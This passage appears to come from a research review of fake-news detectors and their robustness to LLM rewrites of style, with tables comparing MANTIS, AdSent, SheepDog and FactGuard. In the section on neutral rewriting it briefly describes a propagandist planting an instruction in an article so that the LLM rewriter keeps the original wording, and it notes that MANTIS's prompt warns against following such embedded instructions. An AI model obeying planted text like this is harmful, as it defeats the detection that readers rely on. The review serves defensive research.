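$$\text{UASR} = P\big(\text{at least one rewrite gets a wrong verdict} \;\big|\; \text{the original gets the right one}\big)$$

The test uses three rewrites per article, one for each aspect. Fake articles get respectable rewrites and real articles get lurid ones. An untuned Llama-3.1-8B model classified about 309 GossipCop articles correctly in their original form but incorrectly after at least one rewrite. For 165 of these articles, exactly one of the three rewrites caused the error, so a test with a single kind of rewrite would have missed many of them.

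Average accuracy can hide such losses completely. SheepDog's accuracy on GossipCop rises from 76.26% to 77.02% when the framing changes, because the rewrites correct more errors than they cause. Yet 8.61% of its correct verdicts become wrong under at least one of the three rewrites.

A detector can have a low union rate without being accurate. One that labels every article fake never changes a verdict, so it scores a perfect 0%. Untuned Qwen2.5-7B has a lower rate on GossipCop than RoBERTa (10.34% against 15.65%), but it classifies only 54% of the unaltered articles correctly.

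### The method or the larger model?

These are the union attack success rates for the main detectors and for two reduced versions of MANTIS:

| Detector | Model | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | RoBERTa | 17.09% | 15.65% |
| SheepDog | RoBERTa | 16.46% | 8.61% |
| Originals only | Llama-3.1-8B | 11.84% | 9.13% |
| Originals and a random rewrite | Llama-3.1-8B | 9.83% | 8.95% |
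| AdSent | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.64% | 12.87% |
| MANTIS | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.51% | 5.06% |

MANTIS has the lowest rate on both collections, but it also uses a much larger model than SheepDog. Tahmasebi and colleagues note that SheepDog fine-tunes RoBERTa, whose base version has about 125 million parameters. MANTIS and AdSent use a Llama model with 8 billion. Fine-tuning the Llama model on the original articles, without any rewrites, brings the rate down to 11.84% on PolitiFact and 9.13% on GossipCop. The change of model therefore accounts for more than half of the difference between plain RoBERTa and MANTIS on each collection.

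A fairer comparison is the share of failures each method removes from its own base model. On GossipCop, SheepDog lowers RoBERTa's failure rate from 15.65% to 8.61%, and MANTIS lowers Llama's from 9.13% to 5.06%, a 45% reduction in both cases. SheepDog was tested on rewrites by an LLM not used in its training, while MANTIS was trained with the same rewriter and prompts that produced the test. On PolitiFact, MANTIS removes 37% of the failures and SheepDog only 4%. SheepDog's macro-F1 there is also lower than plain RoBERTa's on the unaltered articles and on all three kinds of rewrite.

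The PolitiFact results deserve little weight, however. The test set has only 90 articles, so each one changes accuracy by 1.1 points. AdSent classified 81 of the originals correctly but got seven of those wrong after they were rewritten, while MANTIS lost about six of its 84. Singh and colleagues calculated that a measured accuracy of 74.4% on this set has a 95% confidence interval from 65 to 82%. GossipCop has 1,584 test articles. Rewriting lost MANTIS about 63 correct classifications there and SheepDog about 104, a difference too large to be due to chance.

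AdSent's results on GossipCop are less certain. *MANTIS* reports that AdSent has an accuracy of 79.41% and a macro-F1 of 78.33 on unaltered articles, exactly the figures that Tahmasebi and colleagues had published for neutralised articles. AdSent neutralises everything it classifies, so a new run could produce the same figures. But if they come from the earlier paper instead, they aren't comparable with AdSent's scores on the rewrites.

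The comparison between random and hardest rewrites is the best evidence for the method itself, because everything else stays the same. On GossipCop, adding a random rewrite of each article only lowers the rate from 9.13% to 8.95%, while adding the hardest one lowers it to 5.06%. The originals also matter, since training on the hardest rewrites alone gives 8.73% and lowers macro-F1 on unaltered articles by 3.4 points.

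These figures average only three runs. MANTIS also uses a different $\lambda$ and number of epochs for each collection and lists no validation set, so these settings may be tuned to the test articles. Training RoBERTa on the hardest rewrites, and Llama with SheepDog's losses, would separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

### Publisher styles and Chinese news

To test MANTIS on unfamiliar rewrites, its developers used the four attacks that Wu and colleagues had made with GPT-3.5. They did this only for PolitiFact, and compared the macro-F1 scores with AdSent's:

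| Real news as / fake news as | AdSent | MANTIS |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.90 | 93.53 |
| *National Enquirer* / CNN | 85.47 | 81.95 |
| *National Enquirer* / *New York Times* | 84.38 | 82.95 |
| *The Sun* / CNN | 87.74 | 88.63 |
| *The Sun* / *New York Times* | 86.64 | 87.71 |

MANTIS and AdSent both do better than SheepDog, which scores between 80 and 82 under these attacks. MANTIS is about a point ahead of AdSent when the tabloid is *The Sun* and up to 3.5 points behind when it is the *National Enquirer*, a gap of one to three articles.

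MANTIS loses 11.6 points under the first attack, about as much as undefended RoBERTa lost in Wu and colleagues' tests (11.2). AdSent loses 4.4. MANTIS outscores SheepDog under this attack, but only because it starts from a higher score. Its training on tabloid and mainstream rewrites seems to have given little protection against another LLM's imitation of the *National Enquirer*. *MANTIS* reports no results on these attacks for Llama trained on the originals alone, so the effect of the training is unknown even where MANTIS does well.

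The other transfer test uses Weibo21, a set of 1,350 Chinese news posts on nine topics. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the rewrites from Chinese versions of the same instructions. Both defended detectors had trained only on English celebrity news from GossipCop:

| Detector | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, rewrites | UASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama-3.1-8B | 66.96% | 36.00–49.11% | 62.61% |
| AdSent | 58.67% | 55.85–59.70% | 29.42% |
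| MANTIS | 61.26% | 57.56–61.11% | 18.80% |

MANTIS's classifications change far less often than the untuned model's, so its stability carries over to another language and another rewriter. However, its accuracy does not, as it is nearly six points less accurate on unaltered posts than the model it started from, and untuned Qwen2.5-7B reaches 77%. Accuracy and the union rate together imply that MANTIS classifies a post and all three of its rewrites correctly in 50% of cases, the same share that labelling everything fake would get right. MANTIS may have lost useful cues along with misleading ones, though fine-tuning on celebrity gossip could by itself make a model worse at classifying Chinese news about health or the military.

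### Rewriting the text before classifying it

Input-level defences could make classifiers robust to new styles without invariance training, because an ideal rewriter would turn every version of a story into the same neutral text.

AdSent comes fairly close to this on average. Tahmasebi and colleagues neutralised the sentiment of PolitiFact articles that an LLM had already rewritten as positive, negative or neutral. An untuned Llama model's macro-F1 on these articles stayed within about two points of its score on articles neutralised without that earlier rewrite. Individual verdicts can still differ, as AdSent's union rates show.

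AdSent scored 87.8% on neutralised PolitiFact articles and 79.4% on neutralised GossipCop articles. It also seems to cope better than SheepDog with a new collection. After training on PolitiFact, SheepDog correctly classified 67% of LUN articles and 61% of their neutral versions. Tahmasebi and colleagues report higher scores and a smaller drop for AdSent, but the two methods use very different models.

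The reduced version of MANTIS that learned from original articles alone allows a better comparison, because it fine-tunes the same Llama model without neutral rewriting at any stage. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Test rewrites | PolitiFact: originals only | PolitiFact: AdSent | GossipCop: originals only | GossipCop: AdSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 88.66 | 89.90 | 75.31 | 73.51 |
| Emotion | 91.84 | 92.20 | 76.17 | 74.61 |
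| Framing | 89.10 | 86.50 | 75.41 | 73.68 |

AdSent is slightly ahead in two of six cases and behind in the other four. The fine-tuning settings differ, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it gives little evidence that neutral rewriting adds robustness beyond what the Llama model already has.

Neutral rewriting also takes a lot of compute. On Weibo21, AdSent used 14.03 GPU-hours, 84 times MANTIS's 0.167, and twice as much memory. A propagandist might also target the rewriter by planting a sentence in the article that instructs it to keep the original wording. The rewriting prompt in *MANTIS* includes a warning not to follow any instructions inside the article, but AdSent's prompt does not.

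Another approach is to extract the events from the prose. In *FACTGUARD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an LLM states an article's topic and main content. For the Millbrook item, these might be "flu vaccination at Millbrook Hospital" and "the hospital stopped giving the vaccine after twelve nurses collapsed". An LLM also judges whether the story conflicts with common sense. A small classifier combines both outputs with the original article and learns how much weight to give the LLM's advice.

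On unaltered news, this raised macro-F1 from 76.5 with the article alone to 80.5 on an unbalanced version of GossipCop, and from 76.8 to 80.1 on Weibo21. Removing the extracted content from the full system lowered macro-F1 by about three points on each dataset. The extracted content alone worked as well as the article on GossipCop (76.9) but much worse on Weibo21 (69.0). The extraction may have dropped facts there, or style that helped the classifier, and the scores don't show which.

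FactGuard's resistance to style attacks is unknown because He and colleagues tested none. The classifier still reads the original article, so tone can still influence the verdict. A faster version, FactGuard-D, is trained to imitate the full system's vectors using only the original article. It scores 79.0 and 78.8, but it no longer filters the attacker's prose before encoding it.

### Several rounds of rewriting

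False claims change as people pass them on, and an attacker can imitate this by rewriting a text repeatedly. In *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse*, Gao, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa-large to sort TikTok comments into seven types of climate misinformation, such as denying that the planet is warming. A Llama model then rewrote each comment three times, each time starting from the previous version and using the voice of a particular kind of commenter, such as a political partisan or someone who thinks humanity is doomed. From the original comments to the third round of rewrites, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 52.7% and macro-F1 from 79.4 to 38.5.

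Giving the classifier information about which kind of commenter a text resembled made no reliable difference on the original comments, but it raised macro-F1 on the third-round rewrites to 53.4. Information beyond the wording therefore seems to help most when the wording has changed.

Some of the measured damage may come from wrong labels. Another classifier assigned the original labels, and it agreed only moderately with two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.57 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement). The rewriter was told to keep each comment's type of misinformation, but its target voices included a defender of climate science. It is hard to rewrite "climate change is a hoax" in that voice without changing the claim, which could make the original label wrong.

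Gao and colleagues took the procedure from *MPCG* (Chong, Tang and Tung, 2025), in which an LLM restated PolitiFact claims as a Democrat, a Republican or a moderate would put them. Each new version built on the earlier ones, and detectors lost up to 49.7% of their macro-F1. Because the claims drifted in meaning, a second LLM relabelled each new version against the fact-checkers' evidence. The result therefore measures the effect of changes in meaning as well as style.

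Small errors add up when a text is rewritten several times. If each round preserved the claim as often as the rewrites in *MANTIS* did (58 of 60), 90% of claims would remain intact after three rounds. At the rate of Tahmasebi and colleagues' negative rewrites (seven of ten), only 34% would. A study of repeated rewriting therefore has to check the labels after the last round.

### What a sound test requires

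No published test of a style defence for news meets all of the following requirements:

| Requirement | Studies that meet it |
|---|---|
| Styles and a rewriter that the defence didn't train on | *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations*, *MANTIS* |
| Attackers who adapt to the defence | None |
| The union of several attacks | *MANTIS*, with three rewrites |
| Edits that change the label | None |
| Calibration under attack | Singh and colleagues, on undefended models |
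| Equal models for all methods | Wu and colleagues; *MANTIS* in its ablation |

The most serious omission from these tests is adaptive attackers. Researchers have so far tested every defended news detector only on rewrites made without querying it. Logit pairing, a defence for image classifiers, looked strong until researchers gave the attack more steps. AdStyle searches for prompts that fool its detector, but only during training. Qi and colleagues queried the classifiers they attacked up to 50 times per sentence, but those classifiers had no defence against changes of style.

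Three rewrites overturn 5.06% of MANTIS's correct verdicts on GossipCop. If further rewrites succeeded independently at the same rate, 50 rewrites would overturn about 58%. The real figure is probably lower, because failures tend to cluster on articles near the decision boundary. However, an attacker who knew the six training prompts could succeed more often than one who didn't, by changing something that none of the prompts mentions, such as the article's length.

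The rewrites in *MANTIS* are all meant to be faithful, so the benchmark can't test whether a detector's verdict would change if a "not" were removed. Testing that would require a counterpart to each faithful rewrite, in the same tone but with a decisive fact changed. Chen, Ji and Evans tested the same classifiers on synonyms and antonyms, which is similar, but they only swapped words. RADAR's tests include news with altered facts, but they don't measure whether its verdicts stay the same after a faithful change of style.

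Tests should also report calibration, since a human checker is likely to see only the low-confidence cases. The undefended models that Singh and colleagues tested became much more overconfident under attack. Their calibration error, averaged over the four attack sets, rose by 0.23 to 0.35, depending on the model and collection. On GossipCop, the error was already 0.17 to 0.29 before any attack.

A defence could reduce this overconfidence or increase it. A consistency loss increases it when it copies a confident error from an original to its rewrite. The union rate counts a reversal from 51% to 49% the same as one from 99% to 1%, although a human checker would probably see only the first. Detectors already compute these probabilities, so reporting calibration would require no new experiments.
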